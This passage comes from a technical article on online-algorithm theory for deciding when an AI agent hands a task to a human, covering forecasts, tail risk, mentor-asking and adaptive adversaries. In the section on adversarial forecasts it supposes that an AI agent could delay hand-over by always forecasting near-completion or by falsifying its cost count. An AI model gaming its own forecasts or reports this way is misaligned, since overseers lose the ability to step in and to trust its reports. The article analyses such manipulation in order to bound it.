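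Small errors in the forecast are a problem here too. If the short tasks last 61 steps instead of 60, a system that waits for 60 steps calls the engineer on every task, and the average cost rises from $105 to $150. Waiting for 70 steps would cost an average of $110 if the forecast is exact and $110.50 if it is off by that one step.

Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, build on this idea with a policy that finds the best hand-over time for the forecast and then waits another √*B* steps. They measure the forecast error *η* by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average number of steps the forecast lengths would have to shift to match the true distribution.

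The extra wait adds at most about √*B* to the loss. Only tasks whose lengths differ from the forecast by more than √*B* can still cause an untimely hand-over, and they make up at most a share *η*/√*B* of the total. Each adds about *B*, so together they add about *η*√*B*. The policy's loss compared with the best policy for the true distribution is therefore of order √*B* × max(*η*, 1), and using the policy does not require knowing *η*.

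A second rule makes the policy hand over earlier if very few tasks are forecast to last that long. This keeps the loss to order *B* log *B*, however bad the forecast is. That is a weak guarantee, since handing over at once never loses more than *B*. But Cui and Dinitz prove that if a policy, even a randomized one, loses only about √*B* with exact forecasts, it must lose about *B* log *B* with some wrong ones. A designer who wants more protection can cap the expected cost at 1 + 1/*λ* times the best policy's, but the cost may then be up to 1 + *λ* times as high when the forecast is good.

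### A signal the adversary cannot fake

A forecast can improve the worst case if something guarantees its connection to the truth. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* studies a task that emits one signal at a uniformly random moment between its start and its end. The adversary still picks the task's length but doesn't control where in the task the signal falls. A possible example is a courier's reply that is equally likely to arrive at any point in a dispute.

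An early signal suggests a short task, because it would be an unlikely coincidence in a long one. The best ratios are about 1.478 for deterministic policies and 1.438 for randomized ones, compared with 2 and 1.582 without a signal. A simple deterministic rule already has a ratio of 1.489:

- If the signal comes before 0.117*B*, never hand over.
- If it comes between 0.117*B* and 0.372*B*, hand over at *B*.
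- If there is no signal by 0.372*B*, hand over then.

The first instruction rarely applies to long tasks, so it is less reckless than it looks. If *B* is $100 and a task lasts 1,000 steps, the signal comes that early only 1.17 percent of the time, so these cases add $11.70 to the average cost.

The proof that 1.438 is optimal applies Yao's principle to the random task length described earlier. The task length has a cutoff at about 0.6*B*, and before the cutoff the task ends at twice the usual constant rate. If the signal's density differs from uniform by at most 10 percent, the best deterministic policy's ratio rises by at most about 0.27.

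A forged signal is far more damaging, because after a fake early signal on an endless task, the engineer never takes over. A cap on the waiting time prevents this. If the simple rule hands over at 2.69*B* after an early signal, instead of never, its ratio is at most about 1.53 with genuine signals, and at most about 3.7 even if an adversary forges or blocks the signal.

### When an adversary controls the forecast

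An adversary who controls both the forecast and the task can push the cost up to the robustness bound, but no further while the other assumptions hold. With *r* = 3, the adversary can forecast a long task and end it just as the coding agent hands over at $50. The policy then costs $150 against an optimum of $50. The adversary can also forecast a short task and let it run on. If the policy waits until $200 to hand over, it costs $300 against an optimum of $100.

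In the second case, the adversary only has to give a false forecast about a task that was going to be long anyway, so it doesn't need to control the task. An AI agent that supplied its own forecasts could therefore delay a hand-over by always predicting that it was nearly finished. The window limits that delay to an accumulated cost of 2*B*. A designer who suspects this kind of bias can hand over at *B* after every short forecast, which lowers the worst ratio for those forecasts from 3 to 2 but sacrifices smoothness.

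Average-case guarantees offer less protection because the bound of 1.8 for calibrated forecasts no longer holds once an adversary chooses the probabilities. Only the policy's robustness bound then remains, and it depends on an accurate value of *B* and an accurate count of the costs so far. If the agent can falsify that count as well as the forecast, it can put off the hand-over indefinitely.

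## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

The ratios for random hand-overs are averages over the policy's own coin flips, so some runs can be much worse than the average. Suppose again that an engineer costs $100 and that a coding agent's task would end by itself after $10 of mistakes. The best random rule calls the engineer before that point with probability (e^0.1 − 1)/(e − 1), or about 6 percent. In those runs, the task costs at least $100, ten times the optimum. In the other 94 percent, it costs $10. The expected cost is $15.82, so the expected ratio is still 1.582.

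*Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* points out that if the task would end at $50, the randomized rule has a nearly 38 percent chance of paying at least twice the optimum. The fixed rule that waits until $100 never costs more than about twice the optimum.

### Limiting the worst run

A tail constraint limits the probability that the ratio in a single run exceeds some cap. The strictest kind allows no run to exceed it. With a cap of *γ*, the agent must not hand over before the accumulated cost reaches *B*/(*γ* − 1), which is also where the window for a *γ*-robust fixed rule begins. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* proves that the best expected ratio under such a cap is

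1 + (*γ* − 1)/(1 + *γ*[e^(1 − 1/(*γ* − 1)) − 1]).

For the engineer, this gives the following figures.

| Highest ratio allowed in any run | Earliest hand-over | Best expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | 2 |
| 3 | $50 | 1.679 |
| 5 | $25 | 1.607 |
| 10 | $11 | 1.587 |
| no limit | $0 | 1.582 |

A cap of 3 raises the expected ratio by only 6 percent. The policy that achieves this has a 34 percent chance of calling the engineer when the cost reaches $50, and otherwise calls at a random point between $50 and $100. It adds nothing to the cost of tasks that finish before reaching $50, whereas the unrestricted rule makes them 58 percent more expensive on average. An organisation that hands over only a few tasks a year has good reason to prefer the capped policy.

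Allowing a small chance of exceeding the cap makes the best policy complicated. With a cap of 2, a $50 task exceeds the cap if the engineer arrives in the first $50, and a $75 task if the engineer arrives between $50 and $75. The chance of a hand-over must stay within the limit in each of these intervals and in the ever shorter ones that follow. The best policy uses up its allowed chance early in an interval, makes no calls until the next one begins, and then resumes with a probability that grows faster than before. A mix of the fixed rule and the random one also satisfies the constraint, but has a higher expected ratio.

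Christianson and colleagues also apply their average over the worst share of outcomes to hand-overs. They prove that when costs arrive in whole steps and that share is small enough, the fixed rule is optimal, so a sufficiently cautious designer gains nothing from randomizing. This threshold shrinks slowly as *B* grows, in proportion to 1/log *B*.

### Where a cap costs almost nothing

The growing budgets for several levels of review have much milder tails. Computer scientists call the simplest form of this problem online bidding. A policy tries larger and larger budgets until one covers an unknown requirement, and its total spending is the sum of all the budgets it tried. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the policy picks its first budget at random and multiplies it by *r* each time, no run spends more than *r*²/(*r* − 1)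 times the optimum. The expected ratio is *r*/ln *r*, as before.

A growth factor of e gives the lowest expected ratio, 2.72, and keeps the ratio in every run below 4.31. Doubling the budget at each stage instead lowers that cap to 4 and raises the expected ratio only to 2.89. Both caps also apply to levels of review, because no stage there exceeds its budget.

Basiak and colleagues use a restricted form of Yao's principle to prove that, for growth factors between 2 and e, no policy with the same cap can have a lower expected ratio. A randomized policy that respects a cap can only mix deterministic policies that respect it, so the hard distribution only has to be hard for those policies. An opponent can choose a requirement just above the last budget that failed, so the total spent, including the next budget, must stay within the cap times that failed budget. This limits how fast the budgets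 can grow.

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints* (Kraakman, Krekelberg and colleagues, 2026) independently derives the same trade-off using linear programming. It also covers constraints that allow occasional violations. By its formula, the policy with growth factor e exceeds a ratio of 4 in up to 7 percent of runs. For these constraints, the paper proves what one family of policies can achieve, but not that no other policy can do better.

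Basiak and colleagues also study a problem with repeated decisions, in which data packets wait for an acknowledgment that has a fixed cost and clears all of them at once. For review, we can treat the packets as questions waiting for a clerk, and an acknowledgment as a session in which the clerk answers all of them. Their policy achieves the same combinations of cap and expected ratio as those in the engineer's table. It is less clear whether a better policy exists, because a policy for this problem can react to the arrivals it has seen. Their lower bound improves on the usual 1.582 only for caps below about 2.22.

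### When there is no small loss first

The random hand-over rule costs at most $200 even in its worst run, because each of the agent's mistakes costs a little and the running total can be used to decide when to stop. An agent may delete a database with no backup without making smaller mistakes first, in which case the total reaches the threshold only after the harm is done.

Flipping a coin for each case has a similar weakness. When the worst fraud costs $985, the best coin lets the agent act alone on 2 percent of refund requests. If any one of those frauds would instead bankrupt the shop, using the same coin would be reckless, because after a hundred fraudulent requests there is an 87 percent chance that the agent would have handled at least one of them alone.

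Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their theorems are about asking a human, so they need no analogy with rentals or prices. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If asked, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it.

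Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's objective is the product of its payoffs over all the steps, which equals its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Because the payoffs are conditional probabilities, this holds even if the risks at different steps are not independent.

An agent's chance of avoiding every irreversible mistake is the product of its chances at each step, so it can be tiny even when the average risk per step is low. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at every step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps and about a 0.005 percent chance of getting through 10,000. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier regret bounds for the geometric mean of payoffs make only the average risk per step go to zero, which still allows the chance of getting through every step to shrink toward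 zero.

Ordinary regret bounds have the same problem. Over a million steps, a bound of √*T* allows 1,000 units of regret. That is a good result if each unit is a dollar, since it averages a tenth of a cent per step, but not if each unit is one expected catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and require total regret to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero. A longer run can carry less total risk than a shorter one because the agent knows *T* in advance and can be more cautious from the start of a long one.

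The agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice we learn whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

### Why asking rarely is not enough

To act without asking, the agent must learn something about the current input from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: an action that the mentor chose for a similar input is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. If *π*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for some constant *L* and any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

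|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *μ*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff of action *y* on input *x*.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The result holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows all of them, and *L*, in advance.

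The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's edges but becomes riskier towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the action that is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

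Suppose *L* is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. The proof uses about √(questions × steps) sections, which is 10,000 here. The wrong action's risk peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,900 sections, and there it picks the wrong action half the time on average. That makes about 495,000 wrong actions, whose risks add up to about 12.4. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

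The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask once in each. With a million sections, each would be so narrow that the wrong action's risk could never exceed 1 in 2 million. Even an agent that chose the wrong action at every step would then have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

In the appendix proof, a fair coin flip sets the safe action in each section, and the agent's average regret over these random instances is close to 1. At least one arrangement must then be as bad as the average. Plaut and colleagues describe this as essentially the probabilistic method, and it is also the first inequality in the easy direction of Yao's principle. They don't need the second inequality, which reduces the problem to deterministic policies. Their argument covers randomized agents directly,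 because an agent's own coin flips don't help it guess the safe action in a section where it has never asked. The safe actions are fixed before the agent starts, so the proof requires only an oblivious adversary.

### An agent that asks when a case is unfamiliar

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two measures of simplicity.

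- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is always right. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of inputs.
- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every combination of answers. If only this is finite, the inputs must be "smoothed", meaning that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input that is not too concentrated. For example, it might be allowed to make any range of inputs at most ten times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

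The class of cut-off rules for refund claims has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary using the midpoint strategy described earlier can force mistakes forever. Smoothing prevents this because the adversary can no longer target ever narrower ranges. Plaut and colleagues show that some classes of this kind are manageable even without smoothing, but they have not settled whether all of them are.

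The algorithm keeps a weight for each rule in a finite list that approximates the class. At each step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that gave a different answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this rule recommends.
3. Before acting, it finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose that action. If even this one is too different, the case is unfamiliar, so the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.

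The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the check for unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. The total extra risk is at most the number of wrong actions multiplied by the largest risk of any one of them. This holds because the difference between two products of probabilities is never larger than the sum of the step-by-step differences, provided that the first product's factor is at least as large at every step. The agent still makes mistakes, but only in situations so close to familiar ones that a mistake is unlikely to be catastrophic.

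With one input dimension, the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^(5/6), and the total extra risk shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/3). Over a million steps, that is about 100,000 questions and an extra risk of 1 percent, before constants and logarithms. Nearly all of the questions are random, because the agent asks with probability 10 percent at every step. Unfamiliar inputs, which are more than 0.0001 from any suitable stored input, add about 10,000 questions.

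The constants and logarithms matter a great deal. With *L* = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the explicit bound in the proof allows about 3,000 wrong actions in a million steps, each with an extra risk of up to 0.0001. This makes the guaranteed limit on the total extra risk about 30 percent, not 1 percent. Over a billion steps, the limit falls to about 4 percent, and the agent asks for help on roughly 3 percent of steps. An agent might do much better in practice, but few designers would accept a 30 percent limit on the added chance of an irreparable disaster.

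The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. A human with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with the same chance has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

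### Do similar cases have similar safe actions?

The positive result depends on local generalization, the assumption that the agent can carry knowledge over from similar situations. Plaut and colleagues argue that this ability is fundamental to learning, citing research in psychology and education. They also prove that some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even when inputs are smoothed and the class has finite VC dimension.

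Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption more fully in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They consider spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on two X-rays, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped abruptly at 3 mm, a system that recorded only the size would violate the assumption. They answer that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a better representation would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know this representation or the value of *L*, only how far the current input is from earlier ones.

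This defence is reasonable for X-rays, where doctors know a lot about which differences matter, but weaker for a coding agent. A command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from a command that deletes the real one, and a detector that has seen hundreds of harmless deletions could easily classify the second command as familiar. Some representation does separate the two, but someone has to supply a distance that reflects it, and doing so requires much of the knowledge about danger that the agent was supposed to get from the mentor. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

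The number of dimensions is another obstacle, because the agent needs examples throughout the space of possible inputs. The 2025 algorithm makes fewer queries than the original but allows more risk. The table gives the main terms for a million steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Questions, 2024 algorithm | Total extra risk, 2024 algorithm | Questions, 2025 algorithm | Total extra risk, 2025 algorithm |
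|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

Text representations often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. With 784 coordinates, the agent would ask questions on more than 99 percent of a million steps, according to the formulas for both algorithms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so it would not have to cover the whole space by asking, but they have not analysed this.

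### Actions that change what comes next

In the first paper, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret is measured against a mentor who faces the same inputs. In practice, an agent also has work to do, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know in advance which is which and can't safely try either one, so no agent can guarantee a good result without help or prior knowledge.

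This failure doesn't show up under some definitions of regret. If we compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, an agent stuck in Hell looks optimal, because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards that the mentor and the agent would each earn from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of *T* − 1, nearly the largest possible.

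Under this stricter comparison, the 2025 algorithm's regret and its number of questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) with *n* input dimensions, ignoring logarithms. In one dimension that is *T*^(3/4). The proof splits the regret into regret from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and regret from ending up in worse situations. An agent whose total risk of catastrophe is small enough rarely strays from the situations the mentor would have reached, which limits the second part. The theorem also requires the chances of moving from one situation to another to satisfy local generalization.

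The result allows infinitely many possible situations, whereas earlier guarantees of this type that used a mentor assumed a finite number. In one of those earlier results (Kosoy, 2019), but not in the new one, the agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but may decline to act. An agent that acts in the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret, because the first outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Plaut's algorithm tries an action only when the input is familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic error, and abstains otherwise. When the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number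 of rounds.

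## Does an adversary who watches the policy break the guarantee?

Most of the randomized guarantees so far assume an oblivious adversary, but real inputs can depend on what the policy does. A customer can tell whether a clerk has joined a dispute, and may drop the claim or file another in response. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that even ordinary, non-malicious feedback can undermine a guarantee, because the inputs are then no longer independent of the algorithm's coin flips.

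An adversary who knows a deterministic policy can already predict its every decision, so watching it doesn't weaken the guarantee. For a randomized policy, whether the guarantee holds depends on what the adversary sees before choosing each input and on how we count the adversary's own cost. The theorems below cover online problems in general, including many forms of deferral. The dollar figures are worked examples.

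### Three kinds of adversary

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares three adversaries, all of whom know the policy and its probabilities.

- The oblivious adversary writes down the whole input sequence in advance. The benchmark is the offline optimum for that sequence.
- The adaptive online adversary chooses each input after seeing the policy's earlier decisions, but must also handle that input itself, before seeing what the policy does with it. The benchmark is the cost of the adversary's own decisions.
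- The adaptive offline adversary also chooses each input after seeing the earlier decisions, but handles the inputs only at the end, in the cheapest possible way. The benchmark is the offline optimum for whatever sequence resulted.

Against an adaptive adversary, the inputs depend on the policy's coin flips, so the benchmark is random too. The competitive ratio is then the policy's expected cost divided by the expected benchmark. Borodin and Pankratov show that a policy's ratio can only stay the same or get worse as the adversary gets stronger.

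An adversary who watches the policy can do far more damage than one who doesn't. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer whose fast memory holds one of two pages. Whenever a program requests the missing page, the computer chooses at random which page to hold next. An adaptive adversary, who sees which page is held, can request the missing page every time, while an oblivious one has to guess and has less than a one in a thousand chance of causing ten misses in ten requests.

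### Why coins cannot beat the strongest adversary

Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomizing does not help against an adaptive offline adversary. If some randomized policy has a ratio of *α* against every such adversary, then some deterministic policy does too. We can call this the derandomization theorem.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which the adversary supplies inputs one at a time and the policy makes a decision after each. A position is the record of all the inputs and decisions so far. A position is lost if the adversary can force the policy's cost above *α* times the optimum within a limited number of further steps, whatever the policy does.

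1. The starting position is not lost. If it were, the adversary could push every deterministic policy above *α*. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected cost would also exceed *α* times the expected optimum, which contradicts its guarantee.
2. From a position that is not lost, every possible input leaves the policy at least one decision that leads to another position that is not lost. Otherwise, the adversary could win by choosing that input.
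3. A deterministic policy that always makes such a decision never reaches a lost position, so its cost never exceeds *α* times the optimum.

The argument requires a finite number of possible decisions, and deferral has only two. It also requires the policy to see the whole position, and this condition matters a great deal.

The proof doesn't show how to find the deterministic policy. Ben-David and colleagues cite Deng and Mahajan's game, in which a computer program that flips coins can achieve a ratio of 1, but no program can achieve any finite ratio without them. For many standard problems, however, Ben-David and colleagues show how to construct a good deterministic policy. Other researchers use the theorem to avoid constructing a deterministic algorithm directly. *Deterministic Online Bipartite Edge Coloring* (2024) designs a randomized algorithm that works against adaptive adversaries,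 and concludes that a deterministic algorithm with a similar ratio must exist.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a product theorem about adaptive online adversaries, the middle of the three kinds in strength. If a policy has a ratio of *c* against them, and some policy, perhaps a different one, has a ratio of *d* against oblivious adversaries, then the first policy has a ratio of at most *c* × *d* against adaptive offline adversaries.

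To see why, suppose the adversary handles its own inputs by running the policy with ratio *d*, using private coins. The watched policy's expected cost is at most *c* times the adversary's. The inputs do not depend on the adversary's private coins, so the adversary's expected cost is at most *d* times the optimum. Together, the two theorems show that if a randomized policy has ratio *c* against adaptive online adversaries, then some deterministic policy has ratio at most *c*².

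Paging is an example where the product is exact. One simple algorithm for a fast memory with room for ten pages evicts a random page whenever it needs space. Its ratio is 10 against adaptive online adversaries, and the best ratio any algorithm can guarantee against oblivious adversaries is about 2.93. An adaptive offline adversary can force the simple algorithm's ratio up to the product of these two numbers, about 29.3, although deterministic algorithms can achieve 10 against the same adversary.

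An adaptive adversary can wipe out the advantage of randomizing, which is sometimes large. In online graph colouring, an algorithm must colour each point of a network as it appears, giving different colours to connected points. Kawarabayashi, Yoneda and Yoneda (2026), in *Online Graph Coloring*, give a randomized algorithm whose ratio for *n* points against an oblivious adversary is at most of order *n*(log log *n*)²/(log *n*)². They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can get below order *n*/log *n*.

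### Ending a task just after the hand-over

Suppose again that an engineer costs $100 and each step a coding agent takes on its own costs $1. The best random rule calls the engineer after about $58 of mistakes on average, and has a ratio of about 1.582 when the task's length does not depend on the rule's coin flips. Now suppose an opponent watches the policy and ends every task just after the engineer arrives. The policy then costs about $158 on average, while the optimum, leaving the whole task to the agent, costs about $58.

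In units of the hand-over cost, the average hand-over time is

∫₀¹ *x* e^*x*/(e − 1) d*x* = 1/(e − 1) ≈ 0.582,

so the ratio is 1.582/0.582, which is exactly e, or about 2.72. The rule that was optimal against an oblivious adversary is now worse than simply waiting until the agent's mistakes have cost $100, which still has a ratio of 2.

An adaptive online adversary can do the same damage. It leaves its own copy of the task to the agent, waits for the policy to call the engineer, and then ends the task. It can make its own choice without hindsight because it controls when the task ends.

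No other random rule can beat 2 either. Let *μ* be a rule's average hand-over time on a task that never ends, in units of the hand-over cost. The adversary has two simple options:

- It can end the task just after the hand-over. The policy then pays 1 + *μ* and the adversary pays *μ*, so the ratio is 1 + 1/*μ*.
- It can hand over its own copy at the start and keep the task going. The policy again pays 1 + *μ*, but the adversary pays 1, so the ratio is 1 + *μ*.

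At least one of these is 2 or more, whatever *μ* is. This is the same result as Karlin and colleagues' lower bound of 2 for a computer process waiting for a lock.

A limit on the cost of each run holds no matter how much the adversary sees. For example, if no run can cost more than three times the optimum, no adversary can push the ratio above 3. The table shows this bound for the capped rules from *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*.

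| Hand-over rule | Ratio if the length is fixed in advance | Ratio if the opponent watches |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until $100 | 2 | 2 |
| Random, no run above 3 times the optimum | 1.679 | 2.47 |
| Random, no run above 5 times the optimum | 1.607 | 2.65 |
| Random, no cap | 1.582 | 2.72 |

When inputs react to decisions, a bad ratio does not always mean that a better decision was available. A customer who gives up a dispute as soon as a clerk joins it produces exactly the pattern that leads to 2.72. But the hand-over caused that ending, and without it the dispute would have gone on. The offline optimum takes the final length as given, so it is calculated for a short dispute that the planner could not have had.

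An adaptive opponent weakens the guarantee far more for rationed reviews than for hand-overs. With one review, stakes between $1 and $1,024 and nothing gained from an unused review, the best random threshold had a ratio of 7.93. An adaptive opponent can send a $1 request and watch whether the policy reviews it. If it does, which happens with probability 12.6 percent, the opponent sends a $1,024 request. Otherwise, the opponent stops. The policy catches about 13 cents on average and the planner $130, so the ratio is about 1,031, slightly worse than the ratio of 1,024 from always reviewing the first request.

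### Who moves last, the policy or the stake?

The guarantee is safer when cases are separate and reviews are unlimited, because an earlier decision doesn't affect the cost of a later one. In the earlier game, a review costs $10, the stake is either $1 or $1,000, and the best policy defers each case with probability 11/12, which gives a ratio of 9.25.

Suppose an opponent sees every past decision and fixes the next stake before the policy flips a new coin. Whatever happened earlier, the expected cost of the next case is at most 9.25 times that case's optimum. Adding up the cases gives the same bound for the total, even if the opponent also decides when to stop.

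A policy that flips a coin can guarantee 9.25 against an opponent who watches it, even when the policy is compared with the optimum, although the best deterministic ratio in the game is 10. This doesn't contradict the derandomization theorem, because the theorem covers games in which the policy sees everything the adversary has fixed so far, and here the policy cannot see the current stake. To make the game fit, we would have to treat each stake as part of the adversary's next move, which comes after the policy's decision. Ben-David and colleagues use a game with this order of moves to show that no bound smaller than *c* × *d* would hold in general.

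Moving the stake to the end changes the result completely. The opponent now chooses $1 after every deferral and $1,000 whenever the AI acts alone. Per case, the averages are:

- policy's cost: (11/12) × $10 + (1/12) × $1,000 = $92.50
- offline optimum: (11/12) × $1 + (1/12) × $10 = $1.75

The ratio is 92.5/1.75, or about 52.9. Always deferring still has a ratio of 10. If the policy defers with probability *q*, the ratio is

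[10*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)]/[*q* + 10(1 − *q*)],

which is lowest when *q* = 1. Acting alone on even 1 percent of cases raises it from 10 to 18.3. This is what the theorem predicts, since no coin can do better than the best deterministic policy.

An adaptive online adversary gains nothing from choosing the stake last, because it must first decide whether to review its own copy of the case. If it reviews, it pays $10 and the policy pays at most $92.50 on average. If it does not, its best choice is a stake of $1, on which the policy pays $9.25 on average. In both cases, the policy's average cost is at most 9.25 times the adversary's.

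| Opponent | Random hand-over rule | Coin for separate cases, stake chosen last |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 1.582 | 9.25 |
| Adaptive online | 2.72 | 9.25 |
| Adaptive offline | 2.72 | 52.9 |
| Best deterministic policy, any opponent | 2 | 10 |

Here "oblivious" means that the opponent fixes all the stakes in advance, as usual.

If the opponent can choose the stake last in 1 percent of cases, the coin's ratio reaches 10, and above 1 percent always deferring has the better guarantee. In the original refund shop, with a $5 review and stakes of $1 and $25, the fair coin's ratio rises from 3 to 5 when the opponent chooses the stake last, which is still no worse than the best deterministic policy. Randomizing is riskiest when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

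The stake may not be fixed yet when the policy decides. For example, a customer might be able to change the amount of a claim after learning who will handle it. The shop can restore the order of events that gives 9.25 by recording the final amount before it flips the coin.

*Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) finds a similar dividing line in a different problem. An explorer must visit every point on a loop and return to the start, learning the distances only along the way. The best deterministic ratio is about 1.366, and the paper's randomized algorithm achieves about 1.315. This guarantee holds against an adversary who watches the explorer, as long as the adversary, on revealing a stretch of the loop, commits to whether that stretch is longer than all the others combined. If it is, the best tour avoids that stretch, and the adversary must also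 fix the rest of the loop before the explorer moves.

### Fresh coins and reused coins

Publishing a policy's probabilities does not weaken the guarantee, because even the oblivious adversary knows them. A shop can tell its customers that it reviews eleven claims in twelve and keep its guarantee of 9.25, provided it hides the outcome of each coin flip until the stake is final and never reuses a flip.

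If the system decides the whole stream with a single coin flip, an opponent who watches the first decision knows all the others. The ratio is 37 for a stream of two cases and 50.3 for ten, and it approaches 52.9 as the stream grows. If the opponent can also choose the length of the stream, it can stop after an initial deferral and continue only when the AI is acting alone. The ratio then approaches 100, the same as for never deferring.

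Learning algorithms have the same weakness. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* studies a method that adds random noise to the past losses of several experts and follows whichever expert then looks best. If the algorithm draws the noise only once, an adaptive adversary can eventually work it out and exploit it. Drawing new noise in every round prevents this, and the bounds for oblivious adversaries then also hold for adaptive ones. Plaut and colleagues take the same precaution with the agent that asks a mentor for help. Its random questions come from a separate coin flip at each step, independent of everything before it.

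Reusing random choices can break a guarantee even without an opponent. Woodruff and Zhou describe a classic method for estimating the sum of the squares of a long list of numbers. It assigns a random plus or minus sign to each position in the list, adds up the signed numbers and squares the total. The estimate is right on average for any list that is independent of the signs. But if 1,000 numbers, each 1 or −1, come to match the signs, the estimate is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. Drawing new signs is not always possible, because the method does not store the original numbers. Researchers have therefore hidden the random choices using differential privacy, a technique for limiting what outputs reveal about hidden data.

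A policy that makes one random choice at the start can usually make it step by step instead. In *Online Algorithms with Randomly Infused Advice* (2023), the algorithm does this by computing the probability of each possible decision in each round, given the inputs and decisions so far, and drawing from those probabilities. For the dispute with a $4 hand-over, the shop would call the clerk before the first exchange with probability 15 percent. If the dispute is still with the agent, it would call before the second with probability 24 percent, before the third with probability 43 percent, and before the fourth for certain. The overall chance of calling the clerk at each of the four points is the same as before.

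Fresh flips leave no advance plan to leak, but the ratio for hand-overs stays above 1.582 because the opponent can still react to the hand-over itself. Suppose instead that the coding agent's system draws the hand-over time in advance and the opponent learns it before the task begins. The opponent can then end most tasks after one step and save the longer ones for early hand-overs. With a $100 engineer and $1 steps, this raises the ratio to about 6.7, compared with 2.7 for an opponent who only sees the engineer arrive.

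The conversion needs a record of the past, or at least a summary such as the cost so far. Borodin and El-Yaniv (1997) prove in *On randomization in online computation* that, for paging algorithms with no such memory, drawing all the randomness at the start can give a strictly better ratio than drawing it along the way. The coins also have to be unpredictable, because an opponent who can predict the generator knows every coin in advance. Borodin and Pankratov note that the pseudo-random numbers from ordinary software are good enough for most algorithms but can be a weakness where security matters.

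A coin flip can leak even to an oblivious adversary. Chen and colleagues describe a program that reads its inputs from a list fixed in advance. It flips a coin and, on tails, reads one extra item before the item that matters. If the list is 1, 0, the item that matters is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so it reveals the flip. In a shop, this could happen if reviewing one request took long enough for the next one in line to expire. A later decision would then need a new coin to keep its protection. Chen and colleagues have developed a formal method for proving which random choices in a program stay private, and have checked the method by computer.

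### What remains of Yao's principle

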